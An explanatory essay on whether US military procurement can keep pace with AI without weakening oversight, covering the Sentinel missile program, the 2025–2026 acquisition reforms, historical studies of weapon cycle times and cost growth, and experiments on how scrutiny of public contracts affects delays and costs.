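# Can military procurement keep pace with AI without losing oversight?

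## How weapons are bought and who checks the buying

Military procurement is the buying of equipment for a country's armed forces. It is one part of acquisition, the longer process that runs from deciding that the forces need something, through development and testing, to getting it into use. In the United States, acquiring a major weapon often takes a decade or more, while the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) replace their leading models within months. An armed force that buys AI at its usual pace therefore risks getting systems that their makers have already replaced, but if it hurries, it risks dropping the checks that stop bad or overpriced weapons from reaching the troops.

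Oversight is scrutiny of a purchase by people who do not run it. The United States publishes more about its military buying than other countries do, so most of the evidence on speed and oversight concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### Two meanings of "fast enough"

"Fast enough" can mean fielding equipment sooner than an adversary does, or fielding it before the technology inside goes out of date. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, a reform plan published in November 2025, addresses both. Its first goal is to field technology faster than adversaries do. It also criticizes American arms makers for relying on "obsolescent parts" while commercial industry moves ahead.

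A military can keep pace with its rivals but not with technology, or with technology but not with its rivals. Suppose two rival forces each take ten years to field a system, both choose their AI at the start, and a new generation of AI arrives every six months. Neither falls behind the other, but both end up with AI that is twenty generations old. If one force then cuts its time to five months and the other to two, the slower force has up-to-date technology but still falls behind its rival. Building more of an older weapon may be a good answer to an adversary, but it does nothing about obsolescence. For that, the buyer needs equipment with parts it can swap, which is why the Pentagon wants common components and open standards in its programs.

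An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research, with each improvement helping to produce the next, until technical progress becomes many times faster. At ten times the present rate, a one-year program would see a decade's worth of technical change. It would become very hard to keep weapons from becoming obsolete. Whether it would also become hard to stay ahead of an adversary would depend on whether the adversary had the same AI and could buy any faster.

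### One missile, from need to use

The US Air Force is developing the Sentinel, an intercontinental ballistic missile, to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. The Sentinel is what the Pentagon calls a major program, one of its most expensive weapon projects, and it has followed the traditional route.

That route starts with a stated need. Under the rules of the time, the Air Force wrote down what a new missile had to do, and a council of senior officers from all the services checked that the need was real and that nobody else was already meeting it. Analysts then compared the options, such as extending the life of the old missile, in a study called an analysis of alternatives.

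Money comes through a separate process, which begins about two years before anyone can spend it. The Air Force puts its plans into the Pentagon's budget, and the president sends a request to Congress. Each year Congress passes an authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs, and an appropriations act, which supplies the money, most of it for particular programs. The Pentagon generally has to go back to the defence committees to move a large sum from one program to another.

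Three formal decisions, called milestone reviews, divide the work that follows. A senior official approves technology maturation at Milestone A, full development at Milestone B and production at Milestone C. For a program as large as Sentinel, the official also has a cost estimate from analysts outside the program office. In 2017 the Air Force hired Boeing and Northrop Grumman for early design work. Boeing decided in 2019 not to bid for the next contract (Liang, 2025, *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*), which left Northrop Grumman as the only supplier. With no rival offer to compare, a buyer depends on the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires a contractor to hand over accurate, complete and current cost data before it negotiates a large contract without adequate competition. A contracting officer, the only official with legal authority to bind the government, then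 signs the contract.

The Pentagon approved Sentinel's full development in September 2020, and the program later overran that year's cost estimate by 81 percent. The Pentagon traced most of the growth to the silos and other ground facilities, so the lack of a competitor does not by itself explain it. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which dates from the 1980s, an overrun of that size requires the Pentagon to either end the program or certify to Congress that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel but withdrew its 2020 development approval, known as Milestone B, which sent the program back for restructuring. The check worked, but it came nearly four years after a review had accepted an unrealistic estimate.

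Sentinel has not yet reached the remaining steps. A program office and its contractor first test whether a weapon meets its specifications. Military crews then use it in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether it works. A major program can build a small first batch before that judgement, partly to supply the tests, but by law it cannot start full production until DOT&E has reported to the defence secretary and Congress. The weapon reaches initial operational capability when the first units can use and maintain it. Repairs and upgrades continue for decades, under their own contracts and audits.

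### What each check should catch

Oversight consists of several functions, which different bodies perform, because a purchase can pass one check and fail another. For example, a missile can pass every test and still cost twice a fair price, or fail to fly even though it was bought honestly.

| Function | Main bodies | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to proceed | Milestone officials, requirements boards, outside cost analysts | Commitment to a weapon that nobody needs, that costs too much or that rests on unready technology |
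| Independent testing | The services' test organisations, the operational test office | A weapon that passes its maker's trials and fails in realistic use |
| Financial audit | Defense Contract Audit Agency, inspectors general, Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Overcharging, fraud and waste |
| Legal review | Government lawyers, contracting officers, GAO and the courts | Rigged or unlawful awards, and weapons that would breach the laws of war |
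| Answerability to the legislature | The armed services and appropriations committees, with GAO's help | Spending that Congress never agreed to, and failures for which no official has to answer |

These bodies differ in what they can do about a failure they find. A milestone official can refuse to let a program continue, and Congress can withhold its money. GAO, the audit body of Congress, cannot stop a weapon program, and neither can an inspector general. An inspector general works inside a department, investigates fraud and waste there, and reports to the department's head and to Congress. GAO and inspectors general publish findings and recommendations, but their effect depends on whether someone with power over the program acts on them.

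GAO has more direct leverage over contract awards. A company that loses a competition can file a bid protest, and GAO has 100 days to decide whether the agency followed the rules. Work under the new contract usually waits in the meantime. Protests catch unfair awards but cause delays, and Pentagon officials want Congress to discourage frivolous ones by making some companies pay when their protests fail.

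### The faster routes

Sentinel's route has the most reviews. Congress and the Pentagon have opened several others with fewer.

The middle tier pathway dates from the fiscal 2016 defence authorization act. It serves programs that can build a working prototype, or field a design that already works, within five years. These programs skip the traditional requirements process and most of the milestone reviews. The urgent-need route is for dangers that troops already face. A commander reports a gap, and officials try to fill it within two years, usually with equipment that already exists or is nearly ready. Much of the paperwork and some of the testing happen after the equipment reaches the field.

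The software pathway is based on the idea that software is never really finished. Teams release a working version to users at least once a year and keep revising it. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this the preferred route for software in weapons and business systems, so it is the natural route for much military AI.

A program on any of these routes may use an "other transaction," an agreement that is legally not a procurement contract. It is therefore exempt from many of the standard rules, including the cost-accounting standards that let government auditors see how a contractor arrives at its prices. Officials can negotiate more freely and perhaps faster. For prototypes, the Pentagon may sign one with a "nontraditional" contractor, a firm that has not recently had to apply those accounting standards, or with a traditional firm if the parties share the cost. Consortia that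 include both kinds of firm also qualify. Spending on these prototype agreements has settled at around $10 billion to $15 billion a year, according to GAO figures that Liang reports.

The agreements were intended to bring in new companies, but it is uncertain how far they do so. In August 2025 the Navy made awards through a consortium for prototype work on a nuclear-capable cruise missile, and four of the five winners were traditional defence contractors. GAO found that consortia can make it impossible to measure how much of the work nontraditional firms do. It is also unclear whether a losing bidder can protest. One judge of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled in February 2025 that he could hear such a case, but his ruling does not bind the court's other judges. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether the agreements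 produce better results.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On April 9, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14265, which set a general preference for other transactions and directed the Pentagon to write a plan to transform acquisition. On November 7, Hegseth declared the old acquisition system "dead", and the Pentagon issued the resulting strategy and a set of memoranda to replace it.

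One memorandum ended the joint requirements process that Sentinel had gone through. *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the three forums that will guide its replacement: a board that funds the top priorities, a group that works on early prototypes, and a reserve of money that can be spent quickly on promising solutions. At the Pentagon, portfolio acquisition executives are also replacing the offices that ran groups of programs. Each executive will oversee a set of related systems, trade cost against schedule and performance, and shift money among programs in the set.

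The new executives will also have direct authority over staff in contracting, testing and engineering. Program leaders will supervise and rate the technical experts who certify that a system is safe and suitable. The U.S. Department of War strategy's reason for this is that too many such experts, some without enough expertise, had caused delays and overruns. That may well be true, but oversight means scrutiny by people who do not run the program, and an engineer whose boss wants to meet a deadline is in a weaker position to object. Contracting officers now sit within program teams but still have sole power to bind the government.

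Approval is changing in a similar direction. The Pentagon plans fewer milestone reviews. It will push middle tier approvals down to the lowest level the law permits and replace the advisory boards for those programs with a shared data system, so that senior officials step in only when the data show problems. This could save months of meetings, but the check will be only as good as the data, much of which will come from the programs and contractors under review. The individual services also take back oversight of testing for most programs from the operational test office. In the same strategy, however, officials praise independent cost estimates and ask for more rigorous assessments of whether a technology is ready.

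The Pentagon wants to cut back the special accounting standards and the use of the Truth in Negotiations Act, on the theory that competition between suppliers will keep prices down. Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a research institute, objects that without the accounting standards the government could not meaningfully challenge contractors who overcharge. Who is right depends largely on how often contractors will have a rival. Liang notes that the new rule to keep two suppliers until initial production applies only "where affordable and appropriate", and that senior service officials can waive it. Sentinel lost its second supplier before full development began, and the Pentagon's theory looks weak for weapons of that kind. It is more plausible for drones or software, where many firms can bid.

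Executive policy cannot repeal statutes, so the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government, still applies, as do the laws on bribery and on leaking bid information. Swabb and colleagues, who advise defence companies, warn that these companies must now move faster while their legal duties remain largely unchanged.

Congress mostly agreed with the push for speed. In December 2025 it passed the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which negotiators had built around a House acquisition bill, the SPEED Act. Committee leaders of both parties, quoted by MeriTalk, called the changes "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation". The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) makes the same complaint as Hegseth's speech, that programs take too long to develop, produce and put into operation.

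The lawmakers who supply the money were more guarded. In a January 20, 2026 report on the fiscal 2026 spending bill, they warned against "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems at exorbitant cost", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. They worried that recent job cuts had reduced the number of contracting officers, financial managers and engineers on whom the reform depends. They also called it premature to restructure the budget so that portfolio executives could move money more freely, because the Pentagon's existing requests to shift funds often lacked the required detail. The new executives therefore have less freedom over money than the strategy envisages.

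The same lawmakers ordered the head of GAO to compare at least three requirements that went through the old process with three from the new one. The comparison can show whether the paperwork moves faster, but GAO has a year for the work and few if any of the weapons will have reached the troops by then, so it can hardly judge whether they are better.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026) warns that the overhaul will not yield lasting results without sustained support and structural change. Support in Congress has become less reliable. The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 authorization bill on June 4, 2026, after heated debates about Pentagon acquisition and the war in Iran, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July over the war. The House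 passed its own on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The fiscal year began on October 1 without an authorization act, and on November 17 Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass one.

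## What program records since the 1960s show about reform, speed and cost

The overhaul of 2025 and 2026 is the latest of many. Officials and legislators have been rewriting the rules for major programs since the early 1960s, sometimes to save time but more often to hold down costs. The Pentagon reports the schedules and costs of these programs to Congress, so researchers can compare the results of programs that started under different rules.

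### How long major weapons take

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programs. Forty-three took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, to reach initial operational capability. Another 17 are still in progress and are expected to take 149 months. The dates for the remaining 15 are classified or unreported.

The gap between 132 and 149 months does not prove that programs are slowing down, and GAO calls the difference minimal. At any moment, a list of unfinished programs contains a disproportionate number of slow ones, because a program that takes twenty years stays on the list four times as long as one that takes five.

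GAO expects the 149-month average to grow. It leaves out six programs that are still working out new dates, most of them after long delays. Eight others have pushed back earlier steps, such as operational tests or production reviews, without moving the final date to match. The official date for the Navy's Columbia-class submarine has slipped by six months, but the program expects the first boat at least 18 months later than the contract requires.

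The average excludes programs that fail. The Pentagon recently ended or moved to end three of them: the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the Navy's Constellation frigate and a ground control system for GPS satellites. The ground control system had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion.

In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, Tate (2016) of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, examined whether weapons were taking longer to enter service. He plotted about 100 major programs and their offshoots by the year each entered service, and found that the median cycle time had been about eight years since the late 1980s, with no upward trend. But the most expensive programs were taking longer, and extreme delays were becoming more common. He suspected that these famous cases had given people the impression that everything was slowing down.

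GAO's 11-year average does not refute Tate, because a few twenty-year programs can raise an average without moving the median, and the two samples differ. The 2026 figures fit his finding about expensive programs, but only a new median, calculated his way, would show whether the typical program has become slower since he wrote.

Tate did not expect the stability to last. The amount of software in the most software-heavy programs had grown at least a hundredfold in thirty years. He used a standard model of programming effort to estimate how long it would take to write that much code, then compared the estimates with the actual cycle times of recent weapons. Almost none had taken less time than estimated. If software sets the minimum time, cutting paperwork cannot shorten development below that minimum. The model reflects code that people wrote, so AI programming tools might lower the minimum,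 but someone would still have to integrate the software with the hardware and test the result.

### Whether looser oversight made programs faster

Reformers who want speed often move decisions from the defence secretary's office down to the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Cycle Times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform*, a 2020 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined whether this had worked. Morgan Dwyer and two colleagues collected schedules for more than 200 major programs going back to the early 1960s. They divided the years since then into eight periods of reform and assigned each program to the period in which it started. In some periods, the defence secretary's office tightened its control over programs (centralized oversight), and in others it handed control to the services (decentralized oversight).

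The programs studied in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) took 6.9 years on average and overran their original schedules by 31 percent. That average is probably lower than GAO's 11 years partly because the study counted upgrades and variants as separate programs where possible, and follow-on systems tend to be quicker.

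Programs that started under decentralized oversight took 15.6 months longer on average than those that started under centralized oversight, and their schedule growth was 15.6 percentage points higher.

A review delays a weapon only if the engineering has to stop and wait for it, and engineers can go on designing and testing while their colleagues write documents. CSIS cites an earlier GAO study of 24 programs, whose staff needed two years on average to complete the steps for one milestone review. Documenting the work took 5,600 staff days, more than twenty years of one person's labour. But Dwyer thinks technical difficulty usually determines the finish date. If so, cutting the paperwork would save money and effort but might not deliver the weapon any sooner.

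The results are fragile, though. An earlier version of the study, *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues, 2020), found no statistically significant difference in cycle time (p = 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six), but it did find one in schedule growth (p = 0.04). Five months later, Dwyer reported a strong result for cycle time (p < 0.01) and a weaker one for schedule growth (p = 0.07).

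Between the two versions, the researchers changed their statistical test, dropped the newest unfinished programs and seem to have swapped two labels. Dwyer and colleagues first classed the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, as decentralized and the 1970s as centralized. The later version describes McNamara as centralizing control and his successors as limiting it. McNamara took control of the services' budgets, which supports the later reading, but his office reviewed each program only twice, which supports the earlier one. "Centralized" is a loose measure if the same researchers can classify both decades either way.

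The treatment of unfinished programs may also favour centralized oversight. The most recent centralized period ran from 2008 to 2016, and some of its programs had not been fielded at the time of the research. Their cycle times were forecasts, and programs tend to take longer than forecast. In both versions, programs under looser oversight were not faster on average. That is a reason to doubt that delegating approvals will speed up major weapons programs, but it is not good evidence that centralizing approvals would.

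Dwyer suggests that a strong central office helps because it stops the services from using unrealistic schedules to sell their programs. Tate had proposed measuring a schedule's optimism against the average for similar weapons. If those took eight years and a new program is scheduled to take six, its schedule is 25 percent optimistic. Dwyer and Tate both found that programs with more optimistic schedules slipped more.

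Some schedule growth is simple arithmetic, since a program that promises six years and takes the usual eight has overrun by 33 percent even if nothing unusual went wrong. Tate noticed that slippage was larger than optimism and wondered whether the cause was deeper, but the arithmetic alone would produce some of that gap. In Dwyer's data, optimism explains only about 3 percent of the variation in schedule growth. Her equation predicts 26 percent growth for a program whose schedule is 10 percent optimistic and about 25 percent for a program with no optimism at all. Realistic schedules would help commanders plan, but neither study shows that they make weapons arrive sooner.

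Dwyer also argues that the average program was already fast enough. American military aircraft took 6.6 years on average, while China seems to have taken about 15 years for its J-20 fighter and 10 for its Y-20 transport. The Chinese figures are rough and come from press reports on a handful of systems. The comparison covers only speed relative to an adversary and does not show that the technology in the aircraft was still current. American makers of commercial vehicles cut their development time from about seven years to two over the same decades.

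### Packard's reforms and the cost of weapons

The best evidence that a reform worked concerns cost and comes from 1969. McNamara had favoured "total package" contracts, in which the company that won a competition agreed to develop a weapon, produce it and often help maintain it, at prices set before it had been built. In July 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, ruled out these contracts and discouraged fixed prices for development in general. His "fly before you buy" policy required programs to show that their critical technologies worked before entering full development. He also gave the milestone reviews a clearer structure and took care to get the services to accept it.

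In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, an IDA study, McNicol (2018) examined whether this and later reforms reduced cost growth. He divided the total cost of developing and buying a weapon by the number of units, then compared the final figure with the one planned at the start of full development, now called Milestone B. He removed inflation and adjusted for changes in the number of units, because buying fewer spreads the development cost over fewer weapons and makes each one look more expensive.

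His sample was 156 completed programs that had passed this point between fiscal 1965 and 2009. Unit costs at least doubled in 14 of them, but in 28 the final cost was below the plan.

Money made a large difference. McNicol divided the years into lean and generous periods for defence budgets, with turning points such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Unit costs grew by 42 percent on average in programs approved in lean years and by 15 percent in those approved in generous years. When money is short, programs compete harder for it, and a low estimate helps a program win a place in the budget. McNamara's years in the sample were all lean, so the fair comparison is with lean years under later rules:

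| Rules in force | Lean years (fiscal) | Completed programs | Average unit-cost growth | Programs with growth of 134% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and his successor | 1965–1969 | 16 | 74% | 3 |
| Packard's reforms | 1970–1980 | 49 | 37% | 0 |
| Revised in the early 1980s | 1987–1989 | 11 | 34% | 1 |
| Defense Acquisition Board | 1990–1993, 2001–2002 | 15 | 40% | 0 |
| "Acquisition Reform" | 1994–2000 | 19 | 31% | 1 |

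Average cost growth fell by half after Packard's changes, though earlier researchers disagreed about whether the improvement was real. Drezner and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argued in 1993 that it disappeared after adjusting for program length, since costs have more time to grow in a long program. In McNicol's data, however, 1970s programs lasted longer than 1960s programs (15.1 years against 13.1), so length cannot explain why their costs grew less. A regression that controlled for funding and for the years each program spent in lean and generous funding periods found that cost growth under Packard's rules was 57 percentage points below the 1960s level.

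The evidence rests on very few programs. Without the regression, the fall from 74 to 37 percent is only weakly significant (p = 0.072), and a few programs with extreme cost growth account for much of it. Three of the 16 programs from McNamara's years had cost growth of at least 134 percent, compared with two of the 94 from all the later lean periods. When McNicol excluded the extreme cases and the total package contracts, most of the differences between periods were no longer significant. Packard's reforms seem to have made extreme cost growth rarer, but there is less evidence that they reduced cost growth in ordinary programs.

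The later history of total package contracts supports this. The Pentagon dropped its ban on them in 1977, and three programs of the mid-1980s used similar ones. Unit costs grew by 57 percent for the C-17 transport, 70 percent for the T-45 training jet and 123 percent for the JSTARS radar aircraft. Other programs approved in the same years of generous budgets averaged 12 percent. Three programs are a small sample, but high cost growth disappeared when the contracts did and returned when they were used again, which is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

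Reforms after 1969 brought no further measurable improvement. In the later lean periods, the averages stayed between 31 and 40 percent, and the differences among them could easily be chance. McNicol reviewed the many changes of those decades and concluded that Packard's system had stayed essentially intact. Some changes were trivial or short-lived, and others had different aims, such as access to commercial technology. His study therefore shows little about the effect of replacing the system's core, which is closer to what the Pentagon says it is doing now.

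The figure for 1994–2000 also understates cost growth. Five programs from the late 1990s had very high cost growth, but four of them were still unfinished in 2016, so McNicol left them out of his calculations. He thinks experiments with new kinds of contract may have caused the high growth. During those years the Pentagon also handed much of its responsibility for managing programs to contractors and cut its acquisition workforce by nearly half, according to Dwyer and colleagues.

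However, *The Ever-Changing, Unchanged Defense Acquisition System* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, credits the reforms of the 2000s with controlling cost and delay. Susanna Blume, who wrote it and once led the Pentagon's office for independent cost estimates, points to the fall in the number of Nunn-McCurdy overruns after the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. The programs McNicol studied had all passed Milestone B by the end of fiscal 2009, so he could not test that law's effect. Dwyer's data give Blume some support, since programs that started between 2008 and 2016 had shorter cycle times and less schedule growth than those from the period just before. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and it includes those unfinished programs.

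Even so, Blume does not want more reform. She argues that the existing process is good enough and that constant reorganization takes people away from running their programs. She also notes that those now pushing for speed rarely admit they may have to give up some quality or pay more.

### Bad plans and bad management

An overrun can come from an unrealistic plan or from poor management afterwards. McNicol calls these errors of inception and errors of execution. Overseers can catch an unrealistic plan by reviewing it before approval, but they have to keep monitoring the program to catch poor management.

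To separate errors from deliberate upgrades, McNicol looked at 45 programs approved in the lean years from 1987 to 2002, whose unit costs had grown by 37 percent on average. A Pentagon database suggested that about 12 of the 37 points came from decisions to buy a more capable weapon than planned, so the buyer got more for the extra money. The other 25 points came from mistakes of some kind.

He then looked at programs from the early 1980s, when budgets were generous and mistakes had added only 4 points. He assumed those programs had started with realistic plans, so the 4 points must have come from later mismanagement and outside events. If those causes also added 4 points in lean years, bad plans accounted for the remaining 21. The method is rough because it assumes managers do no worse when money is short, and nobody measured the 21 points directly. Still, management would have to be several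 times worse in lean years to matter as much as the plans.

Arguably, not all 21 points are waste. If the services ask for an expensive system but budget for a cheaper one, the later "growth" is mostly the price of what they asked for, which the country would have paid anyway. McNicol largely accepts this. He cites one published estimate that the disruption from unrealistic plans, such as delays to other programs, adds only 2 to 8 percent to costs, though he thinks the upper end could be higher. He considers the loss of control over spending more damaging. Once a program has received years of funding and made reasonable progress, it tends to get the rest of its money regardless of how it compares with the alternatives, which leaves Congress and the defence secretary with less say over the budget than they appear to have.

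Low cost growth can also hide problems. Among programs approved in lean years after 1969, those that finished before budgets recovered had average cost growth of 15 percent, while most of those that continued into a generous period averaged 45 percent. Some of the longer programs used the new money to add features, and others used it to repair plans that had never been affordable. Where no extra money arrived, unaffordable plans probably led to weapons that did less than promised, which a study of costs cannot detect.

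If McNicol is right about bad plans, the most valuable check is the one before the Pentagon commits to a program. That check failed for Sentinel. Cutting routine reports later in a program would probably do less harm than weakening the scrutiny of its first estimate. Independent cost estimates will help only if someone who can reject the program reads them before it starts. Blume's advice is consistent with this, because what she calls better execution includes realistic schedules and cost estimates.

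### What the averages leave out

None of these studies is an experiment. Weapons programs differ in many ways besides the rules in force when they began, and each set of rules bundled many changes together. McNicol can compare lean budget years across periods, but he has no generous budget years from the 1960s, and his baseline is only 16 programs. Dwyer found that programs took 9.6 months longer if they started while budgets were rising, though this could be chance (p = 0.12). To isolate the effect of scrutiny, researchers need cases in which scrutiny changed and little else did.

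Reformers can make the more basic objection that the records cover only programs the system approved. They leave out ideas that nobody tried because approval would have taken too long, and companies that never bid because they did not want to adopt the government's accounting standards. If heavy oversight does harm mainly by keeping out such ideas and companies, average cycle times could look the same under strict and loose rules even if strict rules left the armed forces much worse off.

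The objection is logically sound, and the records have other gaps that make the system look better than it is. McNicol's database holds 311 programs, but he could analyse only 156, because others had been cancelled, were unfinished or lacked cost data. Tate reports that the Army spent only about a quarter of its development money between 1995 and 2009 on programs that delivered anything to the field. The Marine Corps had sought a fast amphibious troop carrier since 1995, under three successive program names, and in 2016 did not expect one before 2025. Cycle time is measured separately for each program, so no single figure shows the thirty-year wait.

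But the system approved the cancelled programs in the first place, often with technology that was not ready or at a price nobody could afford, so they support the case for a tougher first review at least as much as for a lighter one. Many of the companies that stay away now build weapons without waiting for a contract. Venture capitalists put a record $19 billion into defence and aerospace companies in 2025, according to CNAS, though Blume says it is unclear whether the resulting products will meet the forces' needs or work with their existing equipment. The objection shows that the averages could be missing large losses, but not how large they are or whether lighter oversight would prevent them.

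Major programs are also a poor guide to buying AI. They are only a fraction of what the Pentagon buys, and Dwyer warns that smaller purchases may have different causes of delay. Tate's list of what a military can get quickly is more useful. It includes existing commercial products, upgrades that use proven technology, and new modules for equipment designed to accept them. A commercial AI model could fit all three descriptions. But the aircraft or vehicle must have spare space, power and cooling, and a design that lets engineers swap parts. Designers have to plan for these requirements when they design the platform, often a decade before anyone knows which model will go into it.

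## Experiments and natural experiments on how closely buyers are watched

The effect of scrutiny is easier to isolate in small public contracts than in weapons programs. Governments sign huge numbers of small contracts, and the rules often require closer scrutiny above some arbitrary value. In a few places, researchers have chosen at random which officials to watch.

### Contracts on either side of a line

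Suppose a rule requires extra checks on every contract above $100,000. A contract for $99,000 and one for $101,000 probably involve similar work, firms and risks. If contracts just above the line tend to finish later than those just below it, the extra checks are the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nothing else changes at the line and buyers cannot choose which side a contract falls on. It also measures the effect only near the line, so a comparison at $100,000 gives no direct evidence about a contract for $100 million.

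Calvo, Cui and Serpa (2019), in *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, applied the method to 262,857 US federal projects. Procurement officers actively oversee the contractor's operations when a project's expected budget is above a cutoff, and skip most of those checks when it is below. Oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 percent and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 percent. If the delay figures are shares of the planned duration, a 12-month project would take about three to seven weeks longer. If they are shares of the delay a project would have had anyway, a project that was going to be ten weeks late would slip by another four to ten days.

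Oversight did the most harm when the contractor was new to public projects, when the work was labour-intensive, and when the contract paid a fixed fee with performance incentives. It did the least harm, and sometimes helped, when the contractor was experienced, relied on machines or billed for time and materials. The difference between contract types makes sense, because a firm that bills by the hour can earn more by working slowly, so somebody has to watch the hours. A bonus for good work already gives a firm a reason to do it well, so the "paperwork becomes redundant", as Serpa told Haynes in *Optimizing Oversight for Improved Project Delivery*. The harm to new contractors is awkward for the Pentagon, which wants to attract companies that have never sold to the government.

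### What buyers do to avoid the rules

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied the same kind of federal cutoff, so his results are not fully independent of those above. Below the simplified acquisition threshold, a contracting officer can ask a few firms for informal quotations and pick one. Above it, the officer usually has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, negotiate with the best-rated firms and be ready for a formal protest. In fiscal 2011 the threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000.

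Before the threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000, contracts clustered just below $100,000 and were much rarer just above it. Afterwards they clustered just below $150,000. This bunching shows how much buyers and sellers want to avoid the full procedure. An officer could also stay below the threshold by splitting one purchase into two, which the rules forbid, but Carril found little sign of this. The bunching looked the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once that year. The number of contracts also rose after the change, whereas it would have fallen if the higher threshold had led officers to split fewer purchases.

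Bunching is also a problem for a simple comparison of contracts just above and below the threshold, because buyers partly choose which side their contracts fall on. Carril therefore studied the increase in the threshold, estimating how many contracts of each size agencies would have signed if it had stayed at $100,000. He used contracts far from the threshold to account for changes in budgets. The increase led to about 4,100 extra contracts a year, for purchases that agencies would otherwise have abandoned. Together with contracts that officers no longer shrank to stay under the old threshold, these added more than $500 million to annual spending.

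Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, which no longer had to go through the full procedure, also performed better. Their average delay fell by 5.7 days, or 7 percent, and their average overrun by $2,800, or 32 percent. Agencies modified and terminated fewer of them. The overall gain was small, at 0.03 standard deviations on an index Carril built from five such measures.

Some of these contracts were new purchases, which complicates the comparison. But average performance rose, when it should have fallen if the old rules had been keeping out bad purchases. A bigger worry is that a contract can finish on time and deliver something useless. Carril checked for this by matching contracts to 390 large federal computing projects that agencies' chief information officers had rated. Projects with higher ratings tended to have contracts that scored better on his index. This is reassuring for computing,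 but the index may not work as well for other goods.

### When scrutiny is worth its cost

Carril built a model to estimate how high the threshold should be. Most officers in the model are "aligned", meaning they bargain for the government as hard as they can. The rest are corrupt or lazy, and pay the highest price that will not arouse suspicion. The full procedure forces every officer to bargain properly but costs the agency and the firm an average of $12,800 per contract. Carril estimated that aligned officers handle 82 percent of contracts and that the government gets 40 percent of the gain from a deal when its officer bargains.

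Here is a simplified example that leaves out bunching and the effects on performance. Suppose a contract is worth $200,000 to an agency and costs the firm $150,000 to carry out, so there is $50,000 to share. An aligned officer bargains and secures 40 percent of that, or $20,000, for the government, while a misaligned one pays the full $200,000 and secures nothing. If officers have discretion and 82 percent of them are aligned, the government gains $16,400 on average. Under the full procedure every officer bargains, but paperwork reduces the amount to share to $37,200. The government's 40 percent is then $14,880, so discretion is the better choice in this example.

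If the contract's value and the firm's costs both double, discretion brings the government $32,800 on average, and the full procedure brings $34,880. The paperwork costs the same as before, but a bad officer has more money to waste. In the model, light rules therefore work better for small contracts and strict rules for large ones. The model's best threshold is about $345,000 in 2019 prices, more than twice the $150,000 that applied after 2011.

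The estimate is an extrapolation, since Carril fitted the model to contracts between $50,000 and $200,000. He inferred the 82 percent from the fall in performance above the threshold and did not observe any officer's honesty or effort. The model also holds that share fixed. The best threshold would be lower if bigger unsupervised contracts tempted more officials into corruption, or if Congress cared about scandals for more than the money they waste.

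### Watching the work without holding it up

The American studies concern oversight that gives people more to do, but a 2011 law in Tuscany introduced a lighter form. If a local public work costs at least €500,000 and the region pays at least half, the municipality must check its progress closely and share the results with regional officials, who can press for action when the work slows. Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021), in *The expediting effect of monitoring on infrastructural works*, report that the law added no red tape. They compared 143 projects near the two cutoffs and estimated that monitoring raised the chance of finishing within six months by 63 percentage points. For projects still under way after that, it raised the chance of finishing in the next six months by 24 points. After a year the effect was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that attention from regional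 officials gets small problems solved but cannot fix large ones, which need new technical or legal solutions.

The study is weak evidence for an effect as large as 63 points. The model's coefficients imply that, at the cutoffs, about 26 percent of monitored projects finished within six months, compared with 36 percent of projects that met neither condition. Monitoring appears to help because projects that met only one condition were much slower, and the model assumes that projects meeting both would have been slower still without monitoring. That assumption may be true, but only 49 of the 143 projects were monitored.

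An experiment in Peru provides better evidence, because chance determined which officials knew they were being watched. Lagunes (2017), in *Guardians of accountability*, tested whether outside monitoring would reduce corruption or merely frighten officials into inaction. He randomly split 200 districts that had received money for roads, markets and other local works into two halves. Mayors in one half got four letters over 14 months warning them that Proética, an anti-corruption group, was monitoring their projects in coordination with the national comptroller.

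Kamur reports in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* that the letters reduced the average cost of a project by about 15 percent. Completion rates were similar, at 85 percent in the districts that got letters and 87 percent in the others. The experiment cost at most $130,000 and seems to have saved nearly $9 million. Lagunes also found that unmonitored projects in the same districts cost about as much as the monitored ones, which suggests that officials had not moved their corruption to projects nobody was monitoring. The results do not show whether the cheaper roads and markets were as well built.

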